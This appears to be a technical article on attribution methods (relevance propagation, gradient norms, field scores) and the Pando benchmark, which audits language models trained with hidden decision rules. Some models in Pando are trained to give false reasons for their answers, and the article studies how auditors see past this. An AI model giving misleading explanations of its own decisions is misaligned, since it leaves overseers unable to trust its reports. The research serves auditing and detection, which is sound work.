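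AttnLRP uses plain gradient times input for the softmax, so it does not preserve relevance exactly at that step. With raw scores of 2 and 0, the softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 0.88, gradient times input passes back only 0.21 of that 0.88. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) defend this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* by pointing out that a softmax can give nonzero outputs when all its inputs are zero. For example, two scores of zero give weights of one half each. Part of the output then comes from the operation itself and belongs to no input, like a constant added to a weighted sum.

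Those added constants, or biases, also absorb some relevance in ordinary layers. So even with the attention weights held constant, the token shares add up to exactly Δ only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation by setting all the biases to zero and checking that the shares sum to the output.

RelP has a different purpose. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wanted a fast estimate of what would happen if one replaced a part of the model's internal state with the same part from a run on another prompt. An existing method, attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the two states by the ordinary gradient. RelP keeps the formula but swaps the gradient for a *propagation coefficient* ρ, the vector that comes out of a backward pass with relevance rules:

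RelP score = (state on the other prompt − state on this prompt)·ρ

The relevance of a state is the state times ρ, which replaces the gradient in gradient times input. The procedure needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On a task of identifying who received an object, the procedure's estimates usually matched the results of actually replacing the states better than attribution patching's did.

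Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the constant-attention rule, but they didn't use any attention rule in their experiments. They therefore backpropagated through attention with ordinary derivatives, which count products twice, so the total relevance was not preserved there. They found smaller gains for attention outputs than for other parts of the model and suggest choosing the rules for attention more carefully.

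| Operation | Ordinary gradient | AttnLRP | RelP, as tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Differentiates the divisor | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Activation function | Slope of the curve | g(z)/z | g(z)/z |
| Gate in the feed-forward step | Full credit to both factors | Half each | Half each, in models with gates |
| Attention weights | Full credit to both factors | Half each, then gradient times input through the softmax | Same as the ordinary gradient |

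### Implementation as a modified gradient

Early software for relevance propagation computed the relevances explicitly, layer by layer. A shorter way is to alter a few operations so that an ordinary backward pass produces ρ. Deep-learning libraries have a command that marks a number as constant for the backward pass while leaving its value alone (in PyTorch it is `detach`). For normalisation, one applies the command to the divisor. For a product, one replaces a·b with

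0.5·a·b + constant(0.5·a·b)

The value is still a·b, so the model gives the same answers, but the derivative with respect to a is now 0.5·b. For an activation function, we write g(z) as z times constant(g(z)/z). We then run the backward pass from Δ as usual. Each token's relevance is the dot product of its embedding e_t and its modified gradient ρ_t.

Arras and colleagues proved that this gives the same relevances as the explicit rules, and showed that it also works for AttnLRP. It avoids the fractions in the explicit formula, so it doesn't need a small constant to keep divisors away from zero. Their version of AttnLRP ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the existing software on a small BERT model and about 1.5 to 1.6 times on Llama-3.2-1B.

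The existing software was LXT, an open-source library that has since adopted the shortcut. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* derives the shortcut for a feed-forward step with SiLU, where the only change is to replace the slope with SiLU(z)/z. A complete language model needs changes to its activation functions, attention and normalisation. The rules work better for some models than others. According to LXT's project page, Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2 are supported, but scores for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token. For GPT-2, the page recommends explaining the difference between two outputs, as Δ does.

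### What the RelP score in *Pando* measures

The RelP scores in *Pando*, such as those for the used BMW, use RelP's modified backward pass but not its original formula. That formula compares two prompts, whereas Zhong and colleagues score each listing on its own.

Their scores are most likely the lengths of the modified gradients:

s_t = ‖ρ_t‖

The RelP scores appear to be lengths of the modified gradients. In the README for their code, Zhong and colleagues describe the method as "RelP-modified gradients", and in an analysis that treats RelP as one of the gradient methods, they say that they sum gradient norms over the tokens of each field. The scores for the BMW are also all positive, as lengths must be, whereas ten signed shares of one decision would probably include some negative ones. This is still an inference, because they define the plain gradient norm with a formula but say only that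 RelP scores come from "modified backward passes". Positive scores would also be consistent with taking the length of the entry-by-entry product of ρ_t and e_t.

Zhong and colleagues also leave it unclear which attention rule they used. Their paper credits the method to Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, whose experiments had no attention rule, while the online version credits Achtibat and others, who devised AttnLRP. The choice could matter a lot for these models. To plant a rule in a model, Zhong and colleagues trained small additions to only the query and value weights in each attention step. The queries help determine where the model attends, and the values affect what it takes from there. A backward pass that held the attention weights constant would miss whatever part of the planted rule training had put into the queries.

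Taking a norm discards much of what the rules were built to provide. Consider three tokens with made-up embeddings and modified gradients, in a model where Δ = 3:

| Token | Embedding | Modified gradient | Relevance | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 4 | 2.2 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1.4 |
| C | (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 0 | 4.2 |

The relevances add up to 3. Token A pushed towards yes, B pushed slightly towards no, and C contributed nothing. The norms add up to 7.9, rank C first and do not show that B pushed against the answer.

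When all the rules apply, the norm of a modified gradient is the largest change that a small step of fixed size in the token's embedding could make to the output of the linear stand-in. It isn't a contribution, and because the rules replaced the real slopes, it isn't a sensitivity of the real model either. This norm is harder to interpret than either relevance or the plain gradient norm, but it may still be useful for ranking. In the saturation example, the modified gradients are 3.3 for z and 1 for w, so their norms correctly rank z first even without multiplying by the input. On planted rules, the RelP norm identified the right fields better than the plain gradient norm.

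One can also sum the relevances with their signs kept. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, do this with AttnLRP for models that answer questions about images or sound. They compare the total relevance of the image or sound tokens with that of the text tokens to see how much an answer depends on each. A signed field score would work the same way, summing relevance over the field's tokens.

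### A comparison on six language models

Arras and colleagues tested the rules on subject-verb agreement, where it is known in advance which word should matter. They used about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Every sentence has at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, such as a plural noun right before a verb that should be singular. They used a parser to identify the subject and counted it as the right answer.

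The models were two versions each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2, and they chose the right verb 92% to 97% of the time. For the sentences each model got right, Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They compared AttnLRP with gradient times input, the gradient norm, the older form of LRP, which holds the attention weights constant, and ALTI-Logit, which also splits up the logit but doesn't trace it back through the feed-forward steps. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

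| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
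| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Gradient times input did badly everywhere, and on GPT-2 small it did no better than random scores. LRP and AttnLRP also end by multiplying by the embedding, so their large advantage over gradient times input comes from the changed propagation rules. This is the clearest evidence in the comparison that those changes work.

The best attention rule depended on the model. AttnLRP beat LRP on BERT and Llama but lost to it on GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit did best. Arras and colleagues can't explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar parts. They didn't test Gemma, the model family in *Pando*, so their results don't show which rule would be best there.

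The gradient norm matched AttnLRP on BERT-base but was barely better than random on the two Llama models. Yet Liu and colleagues, using the same two Llama models, found that removing the tokens with the largest gradient norms hurt predictions far more than removing random tokens. The conflict may arise partly because the tests measure different things. A token such as the last word before the verb can matter a great deal to the prediction without being the subject, and in sentences of about eleven tokens, two such tokens are enough to push the subject out of the top two. A field score would avoid some of this problem because it excludes tokens outside the fields, but nobody has checked whether the problem explains the poor results on Llama.

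Even the methods that scored well spread their relevance widely, and no method put more than 41% of its positive relevance on the subject in any model. Arras and colleagues also tested the sign alone, counting a token as part of the subject if its relevance was positive. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit did worse than random because they gave positive relevance to many other words. A positive sign shows that a token supported the model's answer, but it is a poor guide to whether that token should decide the answer.

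The subject should decide the verb, but a model may also rely on other words. Although the models must usually have used the subject, since they were right most of the time despite the misleading nouns, a method loses points whenever it correctly reports that a model relied on something else. Arras and colleagues also found that an earlier benchmark had mislabelled some sentences by taking the first subject as the right one, even when it belonged to another verb. Fixing this raised one measure of accuracy for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

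### Explaining wrong answers on realistic tasks

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried relevance propagation on longer and less tidy material than a car listing with a two-way answer. They collected cases in which language models had failed at mathematics, programming, following instructions or long tasks that involve software tools. The models were mostly from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The target was again a difference of two logits, this time the logit of the wrong token minus that of a right one. Tan and colleagues used the AttnLRP rules because earlier tests had found them the most accurate, even though they don't preserve the total exactly.

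Most of the work went into finding the two tokens, because a wrong answer may be hundreds of tokens long and the error may start at any of them. Tan and colleagues had four language models each mark the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that led to a correct answer when put in the same position. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which corresponds to odds above about 2.7 to 1.

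| Task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair of tokens | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| Using tools (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

About 196 of the 926 failures, roughly one in five, passed these checks. For those cases, Tan and colleagues conclude that the scores were informative about some failures but that the method doesn't always work.

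A yes-or-no question avoids most of the filtering, because the two tokens are known in advance and the decision falls at one position. The minimum logit difference still applies to field scores. Tan and colleagues chose it partly because running the same model at a different numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5. If Δ for a car listing is only 0.3, the model's answer could change with the precision, and the field scores may have no stable decision to explain.

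## Adding token scores up into field scores

A backward pass gives one number per token, but most fields have several tokens. Computing a field score requires deciding which tokens belong to the field, how to combine their scores, and how to average over listings. Each decision can change which field ranks first, even if every token score is correct.

### Which tokens belong to a field

The test listings in *Pando* all follow one pattern, which begins "A 2020 black BMW with 300 horsepower, AWD drivetrain, 30 MPG" and continues with seats, interior, condition and price. The year, colour and brand appear as bare values, while the other seven fields come with extra words, such as "horsepower" or "priced at". If those words count as part of the field, "300 horsepower" has more tokens than "black" for reasons unrelated to the decision rule.

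There is a good case for counting label and unit tokens in a field's score. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that classify rows of a table, treats a name and its value, such as "Age: 50", as a single unit. It hides parts of the input, and hiding only the "50" would leave a label with no value. The reason is different for gradients. The model processes text from left to right, so the "30" in "30 MPG" is still ambiguous when the model reaches it. Word order does little to resolve the ambiguity, because Zhong and colleagues trained their models on about 1,000 sentence patterns with the fields in different orders. Some of the field's effect on Δ therefore passes through the embedding of "MPG".

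On the other hand, "MPG" is the same in every listing. A large gradient there means that replacing the word would change the margin, which isn't a fact about the car. Summing over the value tokens and reporting the name tokens separately is a cleaner way to find out which values matter. Zhong and colleagues sum over the tokens "in each field" but don't specify whether these include names, units and dollar signs.

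Punctuation may distort field scores. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a Google tool that groups tokens into words, sentences or segments that the user defines with a search pattern. In their examples, punctuation and short function words didn't get high scores, although they call this evidence anecdotal. But *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that attribution methods systematically favour particular words and positions. With one family of text classifiers, for example, integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. One solution is to leave the punctuation between fields out of every field's score and check how much of the total score it receives.

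### Sum, mean and maximum

Zhong and colleagues add up the token scores in a field, and so does the Google tool. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead averages the token scores in each sentence. *GBC* (2026), which uses gradients to measure how much one AI agent's output affects another's, defines a mean and a maximum, and describes the maximum as reducing noise from irrelevant tokens.

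Suppose a price has five digits that score 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, and colour has a single token that scores 5. Price ranks higher by the sum (10 to 5) and by the maximum (6 to 5), but colour ranks higher by the mean (5 to 2) because the four low-scoring digits pull down the average for price.

This dilution can be severe in long texts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) covers the related problem of finding the training documents that most affected a model's output. In one test, keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found from 0.01 to 0.30. A price has only about five digits, so the effect on a car listing should be much smaller.

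Averaging can also be used to combine the numbers inside a single token's gradient. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean of those numbers with their L2 norm. Dividing by the number of dimensions can't change a ranking, because that number is the same for every token, but dividing by the number of tokens can, because fields differ in length.

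*PromptRobust* (2023) adds the gradient vectors of a word's tokens before taking the norm of the sum. Gradients that point in opposite directions then cancel out, which can't happen in a sum of norms.

### A worst case and a real replacement

All of these scores have an exact meaning in terms of small changes to the embeddings. Let g_t be the gradient of Δ at token t, and let each embedding in the field move by a small step d_t of length at most ε. To first order, the change in Δ is the sum of the dot products g_t·d_t. As with a single token, each dot product is at most ε‖g_t‖. So the largest first-order change in Δ is

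ε × (sum of ‖g_t‖ over the tokens in the field)

The sum of gradient norms is therefore a worst case in which every token moves in its own most effective direction. Each extra token adds another ε of movement, so a longer field has more ways to change the margin. The other scores are also worst cases, but with different limits on the movement. The last column of this table gives their values for a two-token field with gradients (3, 4) and (0, −2).

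| Field score | Limit on the movement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of norms | Each of the n tokens moves at most ε | 7 |
| Mean of norms | Each of the n tokens moves at most ε/n | 3.5 |
| Largest norm | The lengths of all the steps add up to at most ε | 5 |
| Norm of the summed gradients | All tokens make the same step, of length at most ε | 3.6 |

None of these limits describes what happens when a field takes another value. If new embeddings e′_t replace the old ones e_t, the first-order estimate of the change in Δ is

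sum of g_t·(e′_t − e_t) over the tokens in the field

As with a single token, this estimate has a sign and can be zero even where the norms are large. Raising the BMW's price from $37,259 to $40,259 changes only the first two digits, so the other three contribute nothing to the estimate, but all five add to the sum of norms. Changing a price from $9,500 to $10,500 adds a digit, so the old and new tokens no longer line up and the formula fails.

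After one backward pass, the estimate needs only a few dot products for each further replacement. The sum of norms doesn't require choosing a replacement, which makes it convenient for a first ranking.

### Fields that score high whatever the rule

If longer fields have more room to change, they should score higher even when the model ignores them. Zhong and colleagues published the figures needed to check this. For 80 car-purchase models, each with its own rule of one to four fields, they averaged each field's score separately over the models whose rule included the field and those whose rule didn't. The table gives these averages and the length of each field's value, counting each digit or word as one and ignoring names, units and punctuation. Each ratio is the in-rule average divided by the out-of-rule average.

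| Field | Length | Gradient, out of rule | Gradient, in rule | Ratio | RelP, out of rule | RelP, in rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 45.6 | 211.0 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Year | 4 | 29.6 | 71.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Horsepower | 3 | 36.3 | 127.0 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Miles per gallon | 2 | 20.1 | 175.9 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 18.1 | 5.3 |
| Seats | 1 | 13.7 | 54.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
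| Drivetrain | 1 | 23.8 | 59.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Interior | 1 | 14.9 | 50.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 12.8 | 4.7 |
| Condition | 1 | 14.8 | 34.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Brand | 1 | 14.7 | 41.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Colour | 1 | 8.4 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

Both methods give every field a higher score when it is in the rule, so the scores partly reflect which fields the model uses. But with plain gradients, price averages 45.6 when the model ignores it, more than colour (25.8), condition (34.5) or brand (41.9) when the model uses them. If a model decides by colour alone, an auditor who trusts the raw ranking could easily conclude that it decides by price.

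Dividing each field's score by its average score when the field is not in the rule corrects this. Price then gets 1.0 when it is not in the rule, while colour gets 3.1 and condition gets 2.3 when they are in the rule.

In a straight-line fit, field length accounts for 82% of the variation in the out-of-rule gradient scores and 86% for RelP, and each additional digit adds about 7 to the gradient score. But there are only ten fields, and the long ones are all numbers. Price also comes last in the sentence, closest to the question, so its position might contribute to its score. Length can't explain why drivetrain scores nearly three times as high as colour, unless the tokenizer splits "AWD" and "FWD" into several pieces. Horsepower also scores higher than year despite having fewer digits, perhaps because every year in the data begins with "20".

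Taking the mean over a field's tokens instead of the sum helps plain gradients here but makes RelP slightly worse. We can see this by comparing each field's in-rule average with every other field's out-of-rule average, which gives 90 comparisons per method. With gradient sums, the out-of-rule field scores higher in six of them. Dividing by length reduces this to one, where an unused drivetrain scores higher than a used year. With RelP, the sums produce no such errors, and dividing by length introduces three. These comparisons use averages over many models, and individual models will vary more.

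Zhong and colleagues say that in-rule scores are three to five times the out-of-rule scores for RelP. The ratios of their averages range more widely, from 1.6 for year to 5.6 for colour, and are smallest for the three longest fields. Their variance decomposition found little bias towards particular fields, but it used only the five two-valued fields, so it could not detect a bias towards long numbers.

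### Comparing models and comparing fields

Zhong and colleagues also used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a single listing's score shows whether a field is in the rule. For price, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen listing from a model that uses price has a higher price score than a randomly chosen listing from a model that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

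| Field | Gradient AUC | RelP AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Condition | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Brand | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Interior | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Drivetrain | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Price | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Horsepower | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Seats | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Year | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.90 |

These are good results, especially for scores from single listings, but each AUC compares the same field across models, while an auditor compares different fields within one model. A field that always scores high therefore has no advantage in the AUC, but it would in the auditor's comparison.

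Suppose price always scores between 40 and 50 when the rule doesn't use it and above 200 when the rule does, while colour scores 5 to 10 when unused and 20 to 30 when used. Both fields have an AUC of 1, but price scores higher than colour in every model that uses colour and not price.

The AUC can also understate how useful the scores are to an auditor. If the margin in one model is steeper everywhere, all ten of its fields get higher scores. This makes scores harder to compare between models but doesn't change the ranking within each model. The mean AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 therefore don't measure how often the top-ranked field in a model is the right one.

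For both methods, the five two-valued fields have higher AUCs on average than the five numeric ones (0.95 against 0.85 for RelP). One reason may be that a number's score can depend heavily on which side of the threshold the number falls.

### Averaging over listings

In one clear example, the model's rule depends only on miles per gallon (mpg), and it answers yes for cars with low values. From ten listings and their scores, the language model GPT-5.1 inferred a cut-off of 32 mpg, which correctly predicted 97% of the answers to other listings. Zhong and colleagues give RelP scores for several of the ten listings, but only for the four highest-scoring fields in each.

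| Mpg of the car | Answer | Score for mpg | Highest other field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | No | 43.1 | Horsepower, 17.0 |
| 55 | No | 29.6 | Horsepower, 11.1 |
| 58 | No | 29.6 | Horsepower, 12.9 |
| 30 | Yes | 2.5 | Price, 6.5 |
| 25 | Yes | Not in the top four | Price, 9.0 |

In the three "no" listings, mpg has by far the highest score. In the listing with 30 mpg, it ranks fourth, behind price, horsepower and year, although raising it to 35 should change the answer. Its score there is 2.5, below the average of 3.4 for models that ignore mpg. Horsepower also scores much lower in the two "yes" listings than in the three "no" listings, so the margin may be flatter in general for "yes" listings. Saturation is one possible explanation, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

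Over all ten listings, the right field, mpg, averages 20.7, about twice the 9.8 of second-place horsepower. That lead comes almost entirely from the six "no" listings. If the two "yes" listings not shown here resemble the two that are, all four contribute only about 5% of the total mpg score. With ten "yes" listings, price would probably have ranked first.

That is unlikely in *Pando*, because Zhong and colleagues draw the ten listings from a pool with equal numbers of each answer. But if a lender's model rejects 95% of applications, ten random applications would often include no approvals. It is safer to sample both answers deliberately, average the scores for each answer separately, and look at both rankings before combining them.

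As with SmoothGrad, the order of averaging and taking norms matters. Norms should be taken before averaging so that if a field pushes towards yes in one listing and towards no in another, its effects don't cancel out.

### A reference for a single model

Dividing each field's score by its out-of-rule average helps correct for the field's built-in advantage. Averaging over listings doesn't remove that advantage, since a long price is long in every listing. In the mpg model, the RelP score for mpg becomes 20.7/3.4, or about 6.1. The other nine fields fall between 0.7 and 1.5, so mpg's lead over the runner-up grows from a factor of two to a factor of four.

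The effect is larger for the used BMW, where the rule depends only on condition but price came a close second:

| Field | RelP score for the BMW | Average when out of rule | Score divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Interior | 3.08 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Price | 6.82 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Year | 4.80 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

The price score of 6.82 is slightly below normal for a model that ignores price. Condition now scores nearly three times as high as the next field, based on a single listing. This is a favourable test, because both example models are of the same kind as the 80 used to compute the averages.

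These averages come from models whose rules Zhong and colleagues already knew, so an auditor with one unknown model needs another source. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its stated assumptions, including what the input is compared with. They discuss comparisons with alternative inputs, while the auditor compares a field's score with a typical score for that field, and needs to report that typical score for the same reason.

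The closest substitute is to train control models. The auditor would train each control from the same original model, with the same prompt, to follow a random rule, then average each field's score over the controls that ignore that field. If each control uses one field out of ten, about eleven of a dozen controls will ignore any given field. For the car listings, Zhong and colleagues have released the models and the analysis script. For any other record, the auditor needs training access and enough computing power to train a dozen models, and the controls may have learned their rules differently from the model under audit.

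If an earlier version of the audited model exists, scoring the same listings with it takes less work. The two versions' margins may differ in scale, so each field's share of the total is a better comparison than the raw scores. This shows what fine-tuning changed, which isn't quite the same as what the model uses. If both versions favour cheap cars, price will look unremarkable even though the model uses it.

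A third option is to add a dummy field, such as a five-digit stock number next to the price, and use its score as a reference for numbers of that length. This method needs no second model, but such a field is new to the audited model, which might process the stock number as a price.

*Pando* doesn't test any of these substitutes. Control models seem the best choice when the auditor has the resources to use them, because they measure the quantity that worked in the two examples. Without them, dividing each field's score by its token count is a rough check on plain gradients. If a long field then drops several places, the raw ranking isn't enough to show that the field is decisive, and the auditor should change its value and see whether the answer changes.

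## How well the scores recover a known decision rule

On average, fields that a planted rule uses score higher than fields it ignores, but this doesn't show that someone who has never seen the rule could find it from the scores. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this is possible in *Pando* by giving the scores to an automated auditor, which had to work out the rule and predict the model's answers to new inputs.

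Earlier researchers had also planted known causes in models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) used lexical shortcuts, words that give away the right label, to test whether saliency methods find what a text classifier relies on. It compared many configurations of four popular methods and found that some that earlier work had dismissed could outperform the recommended ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used transformers built with known internal circuits to test methods that search for circuits. *Pando* uses rules that can combine several fields, and it compares each method with an auditor that sees only the model's inputs and answers.

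### The models and the auditor

All the models in *Pando* are versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request to an AI system violates a policy. Each scenario has ten fields, of the same two kinds as in the car listings. Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for every combination of the three scenarios, four difficulty levels and three explanation conditions, 720 in total.

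Each rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which every answer leads to another question or to a final yes or no. In a tree of depth 3, every path tests the same three fields, though the order can vary, and there are eight endpoints. Zhong and colleagues chose the fields at random and set the thresholds for numeric fields near the median. They drew the final answers at random, but required between 40% and 60% of inputs to get a yes. They trained the rules into the model's weights because a method could recover a rule in the prompt directly from the text.

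For each model, the researchers give GPT-5.1 ten inputs with the model's answers, and GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits them. GPT-4.1, an older language model, then applies the rule to 90 other inputs. When testing gradients or RelP, the researchers also give GPT-5.1 the token scores, the field scores and each field's average score over the ten inputs, with a hint that high-scoring fields are more likely to be in the rule. They request a concise rule and mention Occam's razor in the instructions.

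*Pando* gives every method the same ten inputs. According to its LessWrong recap, the earlier benchmark AuditBench compared methods less fairly, because it gave a large budget to an auditor that could question the model but gave sparse autoencoders, which read the model's internal vectors, a fixed set of 50 prompts.

Zhong and colleagues report accuracy and field F1 for each method. Accuracy is the share of the 90 predictions that match the model's answers. Field F1 compares the fields in the written rule with the fields that change the model's answers. If three fields matter and the rule names two of them and nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Because F1 is computed from the written rule, it depends on how well GPT-5.1 used the scores as well as how good they were.

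### Why the test controls explanations

A tool that analyzes a model's internals can appear useful even when prompting the model would reveal its rule just as well. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained a third of the models to give a true reason with each answer, a third to give a false reason, and a third to give only the answer. They took the false reasons from an unrelated decision tree of the same depth.

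They also derived a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the ten answered inputs, V any explanation from the model, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y once D, V and X are known.

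The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy is one half plus the average distance between the probability of yes and one half. Adding W can increase that average distance by at most the average amount that W shifts the probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this shift in terms of the information in W, and taking the average gives the bound.

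If the model's explanation already determines the answer, the information term is zero, so no tool can help a perfect predictor. Otherwise, the bound permits large gains from little information. A gain of 4.7 percentage points requires 0.0044 nats, while learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides 0.69 nats.

The bound applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. It might miss a pattern in the ten examples until a high field score points to it. Its accuracy would then improve even though the score added no information, so a measured gain can overstate what the tool found inside the model.

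### Results without explanations

This table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the 240 models trained to give only an answer. The averages come with 90% confidence intervals.

| Information besides the ten examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient scores | 96.6 | 87.7 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 77.9 ± 2.2 |
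| The model's stated reason | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 ± 2.3 |
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |

RelP scores raised accuracy by 4.7 points and plain gradient scores raised it by 2.9. Accuracy with the methods that read activations stayed within about two points of accuracy with the examples alone. Copying the answer of the most similar example gave 65.1% accuracy.

The interval for plain gradients overlaps the one for examples alone, but this isn't strong evidence against gradients. Every method was tested on the same models and inputs, and much of the spread comes from some rules being harder for all methods. Intervals for the differences would probably be narrower, but Zhong and colleagues don't report them. The other two explanation conditions, which used different models, provide better evidence. In those, RelP beat the examples alone by 6.4 and 3.7 points, and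 gradients by 2.8 and 2.6.

Zhong and colleagues' project page gives higher figures, such as 81.7% for RelP and 77.5% for examples alone. These match the figures above if the ten examples the auditor had already seen are counted as correct predictions, so they don't reflect an improved method.

The scores helped much more with naming the right fields:

| Information besides the ten examples | Precision | Recall | F1, depth 1 | F1, depth 4 | F1, all depths |
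|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 89.6 | 74.2 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 78.4 ± 2.7 |
| Gradient scores | 84.6 | 69.5 | 97.5 | 48.3 | 73.6 ± 3.1 |
| The model's stated reason | 75.0 | 61.9 | 97.8 | 40.9 | 65.7 ± 3.8 |
| None | 69.0 | 59.3 | 92.5 | 34.0 | 61.6 ± 3.9 |

RelP raised F1 by 16.8 points over examples alone, and gradients raised it by 12.0. Neither method's interval overlaps the interval for examples alone. RelP's F1 gain grew from 6.1 points at depth 1 to 22.7 at depth 4. Its accuracy gain was largest at depths 2 and 3, at about 6.5 points, and fell to 3.6 at depth 4.

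At depth 4, the auditor with RelP scores had a precision of 80.8% and a recall of 46.2%. It typically found about two of the four fields, and most of the fields it named were correct. On a complicated rule, the fields such an auditor names are likely to matter, but it may miss others that do.

### Why fields are easier to recover than answers

Recovering a rule takes more than naming its fields. A tree of depth 4 has 15 questions and 16 endings, so ten examples can't cover all the endings. If the endings are equally common, the chance that the examples miss a particular one is (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. An auditor that knew every question and threshold in the tree, but had to learn the final answers from the examples, would therefore have to guess for about half of new inputs, which limits its accuracy to about 74%.

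The same calculation gives about 87% at depth 3 and 97% at depth 2. These figures are rough because they treat the final answers as independent coin flips, but they suggest that much of the error at depth 4 comes from having too few examples. Gradient norms can't make up for the missing examples, because they don't show which values lead to yes.

A field can be left out of the written rule even when its score is high, as one published example shows. The known rule uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The average RelP scores were 14.2 for drivetrain, 12.4 for horsepower, 7.7 for colour and 6.3 for year, so the three correct fields ranked highest. But GPT-5.1 left out horsepower and wrote that the answer is yes only for white cars with front-wheel drive. Its rule got 75% of new answers right.

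Zhong and colleagues explain that GPT-5.1 had instructions to start with a simple rule, and that this two-field rule already fitted most of the examples. The ranking therefore contained the answer, but the rule GPT-5.1 wrote from it did not. An auditor who needs to know which fields matter should read the field scores as well as any rule a language model writes from them.

Field scores are most useful when an auditor can see only a few decisions. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage in accuracy was about 10 points, both without explanations and with misleading ones. The advantage shrank as the number of examples rose towards 50, because more of the rule can then be inferred from the answers alone.

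### Rules that are simpler than they look

Zhong and colleagues write that each rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked 80 of the car-purchase models and found that this is often untrue. Ten of the 20 depth-2 rules and two of the 20 depth-3 rules gave exactly the same answers as a rule with a single field. This happens when both answers to a question lead to the same result.

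The balance requirement makes it likely at depth 2. If each of the four endings covers about a quarter of inputs, 40% to 60% of inputs can get a yes only if exactly two endings are yes. There are six such arrangements. In two of them, the first field decides alone. In two more, the second field decides alone, provided its threshold is the same in both branches. In the last two, the answer depends on how the fields combine, as in "yes to a used Toyota or a new BMW".

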